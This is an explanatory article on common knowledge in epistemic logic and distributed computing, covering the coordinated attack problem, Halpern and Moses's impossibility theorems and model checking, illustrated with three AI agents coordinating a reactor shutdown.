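# Checking that AI agents have common knowledge before they act together

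## What common knowledge is and what it means to check it

A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers use the concept to explain conventions, economists use it in game theory, and computer scientists use it to work out when the separate parts of a system can act together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the sociologist Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis in 1967, the philosopher David Lewis followed with the first full philosophical analysis in 1969, and the game theorist Robert Aumann independently defined the concept in terms of possible worlds in 1976.

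A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late, while each believes that nobody else has heard. If one student then announces it in front of the others, it becomes common knowledge. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, and knows that they know that too.

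Suppose that three AI agents run a chemical reactor. One controls the feed of raw material, one the heating and one the cooling. The reactor is safe while all three keep working, and safe if all three halt at the same moment. Any other way of stopping does damage. The vessel overheats if the cooling stops first, and unreacted material builds up if the heating does. Before the heating agent halts, it needs both a sensor reading that calls for a shutdown and knowledge that the other two are halting now. But the other two are in the same position, and will halt only if they know that everyone else is halting. So the heating agent must also know that the cooling agent knows that all three are halting, and that the cooling agent knows that the feed agent knows it, and each condition requires a further one. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990)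 proved that no finite number of such levels is enough in a similar case, where two generals win only if they attack at the same moment.

### Points, views and knowledge

Halpern and Moses define knowledge in terms of a system's possible executions. A run is a complete description of one execution from time 0 onwards, and they treat a system as the set of all its possible runs. A point (r, t) is a run r together with a time t. At every point, each agent has a view, which is the information it has there. The modeller chooses what the view includes, such as the agent's complete message history or only its current internal state, but the view must depend only on the agent's own history. Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if it has the same view at both.

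An agent i knows a fact at a point, written K_i(fact), if the fact holds at every point of the system that i cannot distinguish from that one. If the fact is false at even one of those points, i does not know it. For example, if the heating agent sends the cooling agent a message over a link that sometimes drops messages, the heating agent has the same view just afterwards whether or not the message arrived. It therefore does not know that the cooling agent received the message, even in a run where the cooling agent did.

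Knowledge in this sense requires less of an agent than everyday knowledge does. An agent knows whatever follows from its view, given the set of runs. What it knows is always true, because the actual point is always among those it cannot rule out. Halpern and Moses stress that the agent need not be aware of what it knows or do any computation to get it. A language-model agent may therefore "know" something in this sense and still answer wrongly when asked about it.

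What counts as common knowledge also depends on which runs the modeller includes. Any fact that holds at every point of the system counts as common knowledge, even among agents whose views contain nothing. If the modeller leaves out the runs in which messages get lost, reliable delivery becomes common knowledge among the agents, whether or not the real network is reliable.

Three further operators describe what a group knows:

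- E(fact), "everyone knows", holds if each agent in the group knows the fact.
- E^k(fact), depth-k shared knowledge, puts "everyone knows that" k times in front of the fact. So E^1(fact) is E(fact), and E^(k+1)(fact) is E(E^k(fact)).
- C(fact), common knowledge, holds if E^k(fact) holds for every k from 1 upwards.

Written out, the last one is an infinite conjunction:

C(fact) = E(fact) and E^2(fact) and E^3(fact) and so on.

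Each level implies all the levels below it, but in some systems the levels are equivalent. Halpern and Moses observe that if processors base everything they know on one shared memory, any fact that one of them knows is common knowledge. If each processor has its own memory and they communicate over a network, every level is strictly stronger than the one before.

The muddy children puzzle shows that one more level of knowledge can change what agents do. Some children are playing, and k of them get mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether any of them can prove that she herself is. The children are truthful, reason perfectly and answer simultaneously. They all answer "no" to the first k-1 questions, and the muddy children answer "yes" to question k. Suppose k = 2 and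 the muddy children are Alice and Bob. When Bob first answers "no", Alice realises that he must see mud on somebody, and since she sees mud only on him, it must be on her. Before the announcement, every child already knew that someone was muddy, but Alice did not know that Bob knew it, because she thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud. Without the announcement, they would therefore have kept answering "no". In general, the children have depth k-1 before their father speaks, and Halpern and Moses point out that the muddy children need depth k to find out that they are muddy, and that depth k is enough. It would not have helped if the father had told each child in secret.

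### Why the infinite conjunction is no obstacle in itself

A program can check for common knowledge without running the infinitely many checks that the definition seems to call for. We can draw every point of the system as a dot and join two dots with a line labelled i whenever agent i has the same view at both. Then K_i(fact) holds at a point if the fact holds at that point and at every dot joined to it by a line labelled i. E(fact) holds if the fact holds at every dot within one step along any agent's line. By induction, E^k(fact) holds if the fact holds at every dot within k steps.

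The reachable set of a point contains every point you can reach from it in a finite number of steps, where each step follows a line belonging to an agent in the group. C(fact) holds at a point exactly when the fact holds throughout its reachable set. If the fact fails somewhere in the set, that place is k steps away for some k, so E^k(fact) fails at the original point. If the fact holds throughout the set, E^k(fact) holds there for every k. Aumann's definition is equivalent. For each agent, he groups the possible worlds that the agent can't tell apart into cells, and a chain of overlapping cells corresponds to a path.

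The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a version of the children's puzzle that is small enough to draw. Cathy, Jennifer and Mark have eaten barbecued ribs, and each may or may not have sauce on their face, which gives eight possible states. Each diner sees only the other two faces, so they can't distinguish two states that differ only in their own. The eight states can be drawn as the corners of a cube, where each edge joins two states that one diner can't distinguish. Cathy's edges run in one direction, Jennifer's in another and Mark's in the third.

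Suppose all three diners are messy, and consider the fact "at least one of us is messy". It is false only at the all-clean corner of the cube, three steps away, so it holds at depth 2 and fails at depth 3, as the general result for k = 3 requires. Now suppose the cook announces the fact, and everyone can count on him to do so whenever it is true. He would have kept quiet if all three were clean, so each diner can now tell the all-clean state from every other state. This removes the three lines that connected the all-clean corner to the rest of the cube. Somebody is messy in every state that can still be reached from the all-messy corner, so the fact is now common knowledge.

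Before the announcement, each diner could see two messy faces, so everybody knew that at least one face was messy, and everybody knew that everybody knew it. This still wasn't common knowledge, because one diner could think that a second might think that a third might think all three faces were clean. A test that only asks each agent which situations it considers possible will therefore miss the all-clean state, even though that state prevents common knowledge.

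In a model with N points, where N is at least 2, a path to any reachable point needs at most N-1 steps, so knowledge to depth N-1 is equivalent to common knowledge. Similarly, in systems that run for ever, common knowledge is the same as E^k for some large enough k, provided that each agent has only finitely many internal states. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) credits this result to Fischer and Immerman. It concludes that the infinite conjunction in the definition is not the reason agents in some systems can never attain common knowledge of new facts, because the same impossibility holds in finite-state systems, where a finite depth is enough.

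### Common knowledge as a fixed point

One can also define common knowledge without mentioning levels at all. When the father has spoken, the children do not go on to learn infinitely many separate facts. They are in a situation S in which every child knows that someone is muddy and also knows that S obtains. Halpern and Moses turn this into an equation for an unknown condition X:

X = E(fact and X).

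The equation has several solutions, including a condition that never holds and "it is common knowledge that the fact and some other fact both hold". Common knowledge of the fact is the greatest solution, meaning that it holds at every point where any other solution holds.

For C, the two definitions agree, as solving the equation step by step shows. Substituting all the points of the system for X on the right-hand side leaves the points where E(fact) holds. Substituting those points for X leaves the points where both E(fact) and E^2(fact) hold. Each round adds a level, and the points that remain after every round are those where the infinite conjunction holds. This set solves the equation because an agent who knows each of infinitely many facts in this sense also knows all of them together.

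The logician Jon Barwise argued in the late 1980s that the fixed-point account is more general, and gave examples that satisfy every level of the hierarchy without being fixed points. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a proof that the accounts coincide whenever knowledge obeys the standard axioms. Knowledge based on views obeys them, so the choice between the accounts doesn't affect the result of a check here. The choice does matter for some weaker forms of common knowledge, in which agents may come to know a fact at different times.

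What the fixed point adds in practice is a finite way to prove that a fact is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses call it the induction rule. Suppose that, at every point of the system where some condition P holds, everyone knows both P and the fact. Then the fact is common knowledge wherever P holds. In symbols:

from "P implies E(P and fact)", infer "P implies C(fact)".

The picture of dots and lines shows why the rule works. If P holds at a dot, everyone there knows both the fact and P, so both must hold at any dot one step away along any agent's line. The same argument then applies from the new dot, so the fact holds at every dot a path can reach, however long the path is.

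For the reactor, P might be "the shared display shows the halt signal and all three agents are reading the display". If every agent who reads the display can be certain that P holds, the halt signal is common knowledge as soon as it appears. This condition must hold at every point, which is demanding. Suppose there is one possible run in which the cooling agent has lost its connection to the display but the heating agent's view is unchanged. Then the heating agent never knows P, even in runs where all the connections work, and the proof fails.

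### Model checking, satisfiability and cost

Checking common knowledge by program is a model checking problem. *Epistemic Logic over Similarity Graphs* (Liang and Wáng, 2023) gives the standard definition: given a formula, a finite model and a state of that model, determine whether the formula is true at that state. For the reactor, the model would contain the three agents, the links between them and everything that can go wrong with those links. The formula might be "if any agent is halting, it is common knowledge that all three are halting". A program can check the formula either at one particular state or at every state, and a safety engineer will usually want the second. *Open Problems in a Logic of Gossips* (Apt and Wojtczak, 2019) treats these as separate problems, since an algorithm for one need not solve the other.

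Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, give an example of a formula about common knowledge. Three cryptographers have had dinner, and either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid. They want to find out whether the agency paid, without exposing a colleague who paid and wants to stay anonymous. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see match, but one who has paid announces the opposite of the truth. If the number of announced mismatches is even, the agency paid. The formula to check is that whenever this number is even, it becomes common knowledge among the three that none of them paid. The formula holds in the model.

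Satisfiability is easily confused with model checking because both involve a formula and an algorithm. A formula is satisfiable if it is true at some state of some model, and valid if it is true at every state of every model in the class under study. "The heating agent knows that the pump is on, and the pump is off" is not satisfiable, since agents know only true things. "It is common knowledge that the pump is on" is satisfiable, but an engineer can't tell from this whether the agents in a particular plant ever reach that state, because only model checking takes a description of the particular system as input.

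The two problems also differ in difficulty. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, report that satisfiability for several agents is in general PSPACE-complete without the common-knowledge operator and EXPTIME-complete with it. Roughly, PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, and EXPTIME contains those it can solve in exponentially growing time. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class. Partly because of this difficulty, attempts to verify real systems by proving theorems in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, attracted little interest. By Lomuscio and Penczek's account, Halpern and Vardi proposed model checking instead in the early 1990s, and van der Meyden and Shilov produced the first work on it for knowledge in multi-agent systems in 1999.

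A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer on every input after finitely many steps. The number of steps can be arbitrarily large, so even EXPTIME-complete problems are decidable. Checking a finite model whose points are listed one by one is decidable because a program can visit them all. Checking may be undecidable when the set of points is infinite, for instance because agents remember histories that can grow without bound.

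Even a decidable check may take too much computation to be practical. Engineers almost always write a program that generates the points of a model instead of listing them, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the program. Lomuscio and Penczek describe this growth under its usual name, the state explosion problem. Twenty yes-or-no variables give up to about a million states, and forty give up to about a trillion, so a check may be impractical even if it takes modest effort per state.

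### What "non-nested" restricts

Some decidability results for common knowledge cover only non-nested formulas, in which no knowledge or common-knowledge operator appears inside another. Apt and Wojtczak (2017), in *Common Knowledge in a Logic of Gossips*, prove such a result for agents that exchange secrets in private calls. They treat K_i ("agent i knows") as common knowledge in a group of one, so the restriction applies to both operators. Whether a formula is nested depends on how it is written. For example, "K_heat(p) and K_cool(q)" is non-nested because the two operators stand side by side, while "K_heat(p and K_cool(q))" is nested because K_cool appears inside K_heat.

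Results limited to non-nested formulas still cover some of what agents know about one another, not only what they know about the world. A single C in front of a plain fact is a non-nested formula, and it is equivalent to an infinite conjunction that contains "the heating agent knows that the cooling agent knows that the feed agent knows the fact" and every other finite chain of this kind. Apt and Wojtczak call their results non-trivial for this reason. Oddly, the permitted language includes C(fact) but excludes "the heating agent knows that the cooling agent knows the fact", which C(fact) implies, because that formula is nested.

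The restriction matters less when members of a group ask about their own common knowledge. If a fact is common knowledge in a group, every member knows that it is, so K_i(C(fact)) is equivalent to C(fact) for any member i, as Fagin and colleagues note. Adding a second C for the same group in front doesn't change the meaning either. But suppose that a fourth agent supervises the reactor and may release a safety lock only when it knows that the other three have common knowledge of the halt. That condition puts a C inside a K, and it can't be simplified in the same way because the supervisor is not in the group.

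## When joint action requires common knowledge, and when it cannot be reached

The claim that the reactor agents need common knowledge before they halt goes back to the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) describes the problem as the first in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

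Two generals are camped on separate hills above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They win if they attack at the same moment, and a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet, and they can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or run into the enemy. Even if he gets through every time, the generals can never arrange an attack if each must first be sure that the other will attack too.

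The two generals will never manage to coordinate their attack. Suppose General A sends "attack at dawn" and the message arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, and he knows that B won't attack without it, so he can't attack yet. B therefore sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. Now A knows that B has the message, but B doesn't know that A knows this, and B realises that A won't attack unless he received the acknowledgement. So A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Each delivery adds one level to what the generals know about each other, but the last sender is always unsure whether his message arrived.

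The generals want the same outcome, so mistrust is not the obstacle. *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* (Halpern, 2018) describes them as one team playing against the environment, which controls whether messages arrive.

A cleverer exchange of messages wouldn't help either. The proof is by induction on the number of messages that have arrived by the time of the attack:

1. If no message has arrived, B has heard of no plan, so a joint attack is impossible.
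2. Suppose that k deliveries are never enough, but that some protocol succeeds with k+1. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. He would therefore attack even if the messenger had lost it. The protocol never lets one general attack alone, so the other would have to attack too, without having received the message.
4. The last message then made no difference, and k deliveries would have been enough, which contradicts step 2.

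The third step concerns a run that did not happen, in which a message is lost. Every message arrived on the actual night, but the generals must also act safely on nights when one does not. Yemini and Cohen published a proof of this kind in 1979 and remarked that such arguments were cumbersome without formal tools. Halpern and Moses proposed knowledge as the tool, because what an agent knows depends on these alternative runs.

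### Why simultaneous action requires common knowledge

Proposition 4 of Halpern and Moses is that in any correct protocol for coordinated attack, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Write "attack" for the fact that both generals are attacking. By the induction rule, it is enough to show that wherever attack holds, both generals know attack. The proof runs as follows:

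1. Take any point (r, t) at which both generals attack, and any point (r', t') that A cannot distinguish from it. A's view here is his complete history, including the readings of his clock if he has one.
2. A's protocol is deterministic, so the same history always leads to the same action. He therefore attacks at (r', t') as well.
3. The protocol is correct, so nobody ever attacks alone. B must therefore also be attacking at (r', t'), and attack holds there.
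4. This applies to every point that A cannot distinguish from (r, t), so A knows attack at (r, t). By the same argument, B knows it too.
5. Since (r, t) could be any point at which the generals attack, "attack implies E(attack)" holds throughout the system. The induction rule turns this into "attack implies C(attack)".

If the generals attacked without common knowledge that both were attacking, some path in the picture of dots and lines would lead from the present point to one where they are not both attacking. Some step on that path would go from a point where both attack to a point where they don't. One of the generals cannot distinguish these two points, so he attacks at both, and at the second he attacks alone. So whenever agents act together without common knowledge that they are doing so, there is a possible run in which one of them acts alone.

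The proof holds for any number of agents and any action. If the reactor agents' protocol guarantees that none of them ever halts without the others, then whenever they halt, it is common knowledge that all three are halting.

The argument for the generals' predicament as a whole makes three assumptions:

- Each agent's action depends only on its history and its clock. A protocol that tosses coins satisfies this if the history includes the results of the tosses. For a language-model agent that samples its outputs, the history would have to include the random numbers behind the samples.
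- The protocol guarantees simultaneity in every run. If the generals accept a small risk that one of them attacks alone, step 3 fails.
- Without any communication, neither general attacks. Proposition 4 does not need this assumption, but the impossibility result does. As Halpern explains, it excludes trivial solutions, such as a standing order to attack at dawn whatever happens.

### When messages may not arrive

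The generals cannot reach the common knowledge that Proposition 4 requires, however many messages they exchange. Theorem 5 of Halpern and Moses proves this for every system in which communication is not guaranteed, which they define by two conditions. First, at any point, it is possible that nobody receives any further messages. Second, an agent that has received no messages for a while cannot rule out that the others have received none in that time either.

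In such a system, a fact is common knowledge at a given time exactly when it would also have been common knowledge at that time if no message had arrived, given the same starting conditions and clock readings. The proof removes deliveries one at a time. Every member of a group knows what is common knowledge in it, so if one member has the same view at two points, the same facts are common knowledge at both.

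Suppose five messages have arrived by midnight, the last of them at B's camp. A has received nothing since, so at midnight A cannot distinguish this run from one in which the fifth message had not reached B. The same facts are therefore common knowledge at midnight in both runs. In the second run only four messages have arrived, the last of them at A's camp, so B cannot distinguish it from a run in which the fourth had not arrived either. After five such steps, we reach a run in which no messages have arrived and the same facts are still common knowledge.

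The generals can still reach any finite depth of knowledge if enough messages arrive, but each level depends on a delivery that could have failed. In a finite-state system, some finite depth amounts to common knowledge, and Fagin and colleagues suggest thinking of that depth as a number so large that the agents can't count up to it.

Corollary 6, the impossibility of coordinated attack, now follows. In a run where no messages are delivered, neither general attacks, so it is never true that both are attacking, and this cannot be common knowledge. By Theorem 5, it is not common knowledge in any other run either. By Proposition 4, the generals cannot attack unless it is common knowledge that both are attacking. Therefore, if a protocol guarantees that neither general attacks alone, neither ever attacks.

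Theorem 5 allows some facts to become common knowledge without messages. If both generals can read the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Reactor agents with a shared clock could therefore halt together at five every day, even over a network that loses every message. But they could not guarantee that they would halt together in response to a sensor reading that only one of them has seen.

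### What a small risk of disagreement costs

If the agents give up the guarantee, the task becomes possible, but it can take many messages. Varghese and Lynch studied a version in which agents may toss coins and may disagree with a small probability. As Lehnherr and Rajsbaum describe it, the agents exchange messages for R rounds, and then each decides whether to attack. If any agent opposed attacking at the start, none may attack. If all were in favour and every message arrived, all must attack. An adversary chooses which messages are lost but cannot see the results of the coin tosses.

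In Varghese and Lynch's algorithm, one agent draws a random number k between 1 and R and includes it in its messages. Each agent tracks an information level, which starts at 0. It reaches level 1 when it has heard from all the others, directly or through another agent, and level n+1 when it learns that all the others have reached level n. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that an agent at level n knows that the group has depth n-1 shared knowledge of everyone's starting position. At the end, an agent attacks if everyone was in favour and its own level is at least k. Two agents' levels can differ by at most one, because no agent reaches level n before learning that the others have reached n-1. The agents therefore disagree only if their levels differ and k equals the higher one, which has probability at most 1/R.

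Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also prove that no algorithm can do better, which closes a small gap left by the earlier lower bound of 1/(R+1). An agent at level 0 must not attack, because an agent it hasn't heard from may be against the attack. Agents gain at most one level of knowledge per round, so R rounds allow at most R levels. Each level can raise the probability that an agent attacks by no more than the permitted risk of disagreement. If every message arrives, the agent has to attack with certainty by the end, so the permitted risk must be at least 1/R, and reducing it to one in a million takes a million rounds.

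This figure applies to the worst possible pattern of losses. If each message independently had a known chance of arriving, General A could send many copies and attack, and the risk would fall much faster. But Halpern warns that such probabilities are often very hard to estimate, because losses in real networks frequently come from congestion.

### When messages arrive, but with no deadline

Suppose instead that the network never loses a message but may delay it for any length of time. Theorem 7 of Halpern and Moses establishes the same conclusion for these systems as Theorem 5 does for lossy ones, with the same proof, which uses only the second of the two conditions. At midnight, a message that will arrive next week has had no more effect on its recipient than one that will never arrive. As Halpern puts it, no message's arrival can ever become common knowledge in such a system. A queue that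 retries until delivery succeeds is therefore not enough for the reactor agents if there is no upper limit on how long delivery may take.

But an upper limit may not be enough either. Halpern and Moses show this with two processors, R2 and D2, and a link on which every message from R2 reaches D2 either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. Both processors can count on this. At time t_S, R2 sends a message that doesn't mention when it was sent, and D2 receives it at time t_D. Let "sent" be the fact that R2 has sent the message. Knowledge of it then builds up as follows:

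- At t_D, D2 knows sent.
- R2 does not know which of the two delays occurred, so it has to wait until t_S + ε to be sure that the message has arrived. From then on, R2 knows that D2 knows sent.
- D2 knows that R2 has to wait for ε seconds after sending. But as far as D2 can tell, the message arrived immediately and R2 sent it at t_D. D2 therefore has to wait until t_D + ε before it knows that R2 knows that D2 knows sent.
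- R2 has to allow for the possibility that t_D was as late as t_S + ε. It therefore has to wait until t_S + 2ε for the next level.

Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds, so (K_R K_D)^k(sent) holds only from t_S + kε onwards. Common knowledge requires this for every k, so the processors never attain it, even if ε is a millisecond and they gain a thousand levels every second. A faster link doesn't change this unless it removes the uncertainty about delivery time altogether.

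The reachable set shows the same thing. Suppose the message took ε seconds to arrive. D2 can't distinguish this run from a second, in which R2 sent the message ε seconds later and it arrived immediately. R2 can't distinguish the second run from a third, in which it sent the message at the same time but delivery took ε seconds. D2 can't distinguish the third from a fourth, in which R2 sent the message another ε seconds later and it arrived immediately. Every two steps make the sending time ε seconds later, so whatever the time is now, some path leads to a run in which R2 has not sent the message yet.

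### When clocks and delays are slightly imprecise

R2 and D2 fail because a fact becomes common knowledge only if every member's view changes at the same instant, and theirs can't. Theorem 8 of Halpern and Moses applies to systems with temporal imprecision, in which any agent might be running very slightly ahead of or behind the others. Halpern and Moses show that a system has this property if there is some uncertainty, however small, about when each agent started and how long each message takes. In such a system, a fact is common knowledge at a given time in a run exactly when it was already common knowledge at time 0.

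The proof compares a run with a copy in which the cooling agent starts, and does everything else, a tiny interval δ later. In the copy, messages to the cooling agent take δ longer and messages from it take δ less, so the other agents notice no difference. The interval must be small enough to keep these delivery times within their limits. At noon in the copy, the heating agent has the same view as at noon in the original run, and the cooling agent has the view it had in the original at δ before noon. These two matching views link noon in the original to a slightly earlier time in the same run. Repeating the two steps leads back to time 0, so nothing can have become common knowledge in between.

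This result is more restrictive than the other two because it holds even if the network delivers every message within a fixed time limit. It doesn't apply to the five o'clock example, because a system with a perfectly shared clock has no temporal imprecision.

Measuring the network may not remove the imprecision. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) study two agents that send each other signals at every step but don't know how far apart their clocks are. The agents may work out how long a round trip takes, but not how long each direction takes. A 20-millisecond round trip, for example, could be 9 milliseconds out and 11 back, or 11 out and 9 back. This uncertainty alone prevents new common knowledge, even if the round-trip time has been common knowledge from the start. If the agents learn the delay in either direction, new common knowledge becomes possible.

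People face the same limit. Gonczarowski and Moses point out that, because internet delays fluctuate, none of the new ideas that people raise in a video meeting are common knowledge by the end of it. Similarly, the usual analysis of the muddy children puzzle assumes that the children all take in their father's words at exactly the same instant, which real children do not. People and computers still coordinate all the time because, Halpern and Moses argue, most coordination does not require exact simultaneity and can rely on weaker states, such as ε-common, eventual and timestamped common knowledge.

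### When common knowledge is attainable

R2 and D2 could reach common knowledge if every message took exactly ε seconds and both processors could count on this. R2's message would arrive at t_S + ε, and at that moment it would become common knowledge that R2 had sent it. D2 could work out when R2 sent the message, and R2 could work out when D2 received it. Halpern and Moses stress that the obstacle was uncertainty about the delay, not the delay itself.

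A shared clock also solves the problem if R2 includes the sending time in the message. Delivery may still take 0 or ε seconds, but at t_S + ε it becomes common knowledge that R2 sent the message. To prove this with the induction rule, let P be "R2 sent a message with the timestamp t_S, and the clock reads t_S + ε or later". Whenever P holds, R2 knows it, because it remembers sending the message and can read the clock. D2 knows it too, because by then it has received the message. P is therefore common knowledge whenever it holds, even though R2 still doesn't know exactly when the message arrived.

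The clock would not be enough without the timestamp. D2 would see when the message arrived but not when R2 sent it, so the chain of later and later sending times would remain.

In the reactor example, suppose the network delivers every message within one second and all three agents read the same clock. At 12:00:00 the heating agent sends the others a timestamped order to halt at 12:00:05. From 12:00:01 the order is common knowledge, so the agents can safely halt together at 12:00:05. This works only if the delivery limit holds in every possible run, as the connections to the shared display had to.

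Fagin and colleagues describe what these cases have in common. They take one event for each member of the group, visible in that member's own view, and call the events perfectly coordinated if they always happen at exactly the same points. Examples are the ticks of a global clock, if every agent registers them simultaneously, and a handshake, because neither person can shake hands alone. Whenever such events happen, it is common knowledge that they are happening. Conversely, the members always come to know that a fact is common knowledge at the same point, so new common knowledge requires a simultaneous change in all their views. In a system with temporal imprecision, the only perfectly coordinated events are those that hold throughout a run or not at all. Modellers can build in shared events by treating an interaction as a single indivisible step, as gossip logics do with calls.

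Even when agents share a clock and messages arrive by a deadline, agents still need to send the right messages to gain common knowledge. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (Ben-Zvi, 2011) analyses synchronous systems, where agents can learn from the passage of time as well as from messages. To gain common knowledge in these systems, a group needs a "centibroom", a structure that combines message passing with timing constraints.

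### What a checker can report

In many systems, then, it never becomes common knowledge that all three agents are halting. A checker can report this, but a better algorithm or a longer search won't change the result. Engineers have to either change the system, for instance by adding a shared clock and a guaranteed limit on message delivery time, or settle for a weaker kind of coordination.

A positive result can also mislead. Suppose an engineer checks the formula "if any agent is halting, it is common knowledge that all three are halting" for agents that communicate over a lossy network and have no standing plan to halt. By the reasoning behind Corollary 6, a protocol can satisfy this formula at every point only if no agent ever halts. Such a protocol passes the check but leaves the plant with no working shutdown. The engineer therefore also needs to check that the agents halt in some run,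 although no protocol for such a network can pass both checks.

Whether agents can reach common knowledge also depends on how the model represents time and failures. Fagin and colleagues observe that a model with coarse time steps may contain no temporal imprecision. If every agent receives a broadcast in the same round, its content can become common knowledge in that model. The content may not become common knowledge in a model that tracks the same system by the nanosecond.

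Limiting the number of failures in the model has a similar effect. Suppose a modeller keeps the model small by assuming that the network loses at most two messages in total. If the agents share a clock and each round has a fixed length, the heating agent can send three timestamped copies of its order to each of the others, and at least one copy will reach each agent. After the third round the order is common knowledge, and the checker will correctly report this. But if the network in the actual plant can lose all three copies, the agents may still halt one at a time.

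## How a program checks common knowledge in a finite model

A program can decide whether a fact is common knowledge by exploring the reachable set. Its input is a finite list of points, each agent's view at each point, and a note of where the fact holds. For a chosen point, it takes these steps:

1. For each agent in the group, sort the points into cells, so that two points share a cell exactly when the agent has the same view at both.
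2. Mark the chosen point as seen and put it on a to-do list.
3. Take a point off the list. If the fact fails there, stop and answer "no".
4. Otherwise, find the cells that contain this point, one for each agent. Mark every unseen point in them and add it to the list.
5. If the list is empty, answer "yes". Otherwise go back to step 3.

The program adds each point to the list at most once, so it always finishes. It answers "yes" only after it has visited every reachable point and found the fact true at each one. If it also records how it reached each point, it can return a "no" with a path to a point where the fact is false, and the engineer can see from the path which agent is unsure of what.

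The sorting in step 1 keeps the computation fast. A cell of a thousand points replaces about half a million lines between pairs of points, and the program only has to process the cell once. With N points and n agents, the number of steps is roughly proportional to N × n. For a million points and three agents, that is a few million steps, which a laptop finishes in seconds.

Checking every point takes hardly more time than checking one. Indistinguishability works in both directions, so if one point is reachable from another, the two have the same reachable set. The points therefore fall into separate groups, and a fact is common knowledge either at every point in a group or at none of them. For a nested formula, the program starts with the innermost operator, labels each point with the result, and then treats that label as a plain fact. Lomuscio and Raimondi, in *The complexity of model checking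 concurrent programs against CTLK specifications*, report that checking formulas with only K operators takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. The time is still polynomial when formulas also include common knowledge.

### Halting the reactor, step by step

The heating agent is agent 1, the feed agent is agent 2 and the cooling agent is agent 3. If agent 1 sees a hazard, it sends "halt" to agents 2 and 3. Otherwise it sends nothing. The agents share a clock and work in rounds of fixed length. A message arrives by the end of the round in which it was sent, or not at all. Agents 2 and 3 never reply. An agent's view is everything it has seen so far, together with the time. The fact to check is "agent 1 has seen a hazard", or "hazard" for short.

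If the network delivers every message, there are two points after one round, one with no hazard and one where agent 1 saw a hazard and both copies arrived. All three agents can tell these points apart, so the search from the hazard point finds no other point to visit. It returns "yes", which means the hazard is common knowledge.

Now suppose that the network may lose either copy or both. There are five points after the round:

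| What happened | Agent 1 has seen | Agent 2 has received | Agent 3 has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | no hazard | nothing | nothing |
| Hazard, both copies arrive | hazard | "halt" | "halt" |
| Hazard, only agent 2's copy arrives | hazard | "halt" | nothing |
| Hazard, only agent 3's copy arrives | hazard | nothing | "halt" |
| Hazard, neither copy arrives | hazard | nothing | nothing |

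The search starts at the point where both copies arrive. Agent 1 has the same view at all four hazard points, so its cell contains them all. The cells of agents 2 and 3 add no new points. There is a hazard at each of the four points, so everyone knows about it and E(hazard) holds. The search then moves to the point where only agent 3's copy arrives. Agent 2 has received nothing there and has the same view as at the point with no hazard. That point is two steps from the start, so E^2(hazard) and C(hazard) both fail.

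Agent 1 can't rule out that the network lost agent 2's copy, and in that case agent 2 couldn't rule out that there was no hazard. So the agents don't have common knowledge of the hazard, even though both copies arrived.

Repeating the message helps if the model limits the number of losses. Suppose agent 1 sends both copies again in a second round, and the network loses at most one of the four messages. After round 1 the program still answers "no", because agent 1 can't rule out that agent 2's first copy was lost. After round 2 there are six points: no hazard, a hazard with no losses, and a hazard with one of the four possible losses. At all five hazard points, agents 2 and 3 have each received at least one copy, so every agent can tell these points from the no-hazard point. A search from any hazard point therefore reaches only hazard points and answers "yes", even though the agents may not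 know whether a message was lost.

The agents can now follow a rule that each one halts at the end of round 2 if it has seen the hazard or received at least one copy. In this model they always halt together.

The last example adds one run to the model, in which the network loses both of agent 2's copies and delivers both of agent 3's. The model now has seven points after round 2. At the new point, agent 1 has the same view as at every other hazard point, and agent 2 has the same view as at the point with no hazard. Every hazard point is therefore within two steps of the point with no hazard, so the hazard is no longer common knowledge at any hazard point. At the point where all four messages arrived, the agents' shared knowledge of the hazard drops from every depth to depth 1.

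The new run is also the one where the halting rule fails. Agents 1 and 3 halt, but agent 2 keeps feeding in raw material, and unreacted material builds up.

### The verdict depends on the fault model

When every message arrives, the agents in the last two models send the same messages and have the same views, but they have common knowledge in only one of the models. An engineer therefore can't establish common knowledge from the logs of a live system, even if the logs are complete.

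The program's answer also doesn't depend on how likely the extra run is. If the network loses each message independently with a probability of 1%, this run occurs in about one hazard in 10,000. The answer would be the same if it occurred in one in a billion.

Adding runs to a model adds points and lines but removes none, so it can destroy common knowledge of a plain fact but never create it. If the fault model includes failures that can't happen, the checker may therefore return "no" when the true answer is "yes", and the agents lose an opportunity to act. The checker may wrongly return "yes" if the fault model omits failures that can happen.

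Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, build each system from the rules for exchanging information, the rules for deciding, and an explicit fault model, which specifies the failures that can occur. They limit the number of faulty agents, whereas the reactor example limited the number of lost messages. In their crash model, an agent sends some of its messages in the round when it crashes and none in later rounds. In their sending-omissions model, a faulty agent may fail to send some or all of its messages but still receives every message others send it.

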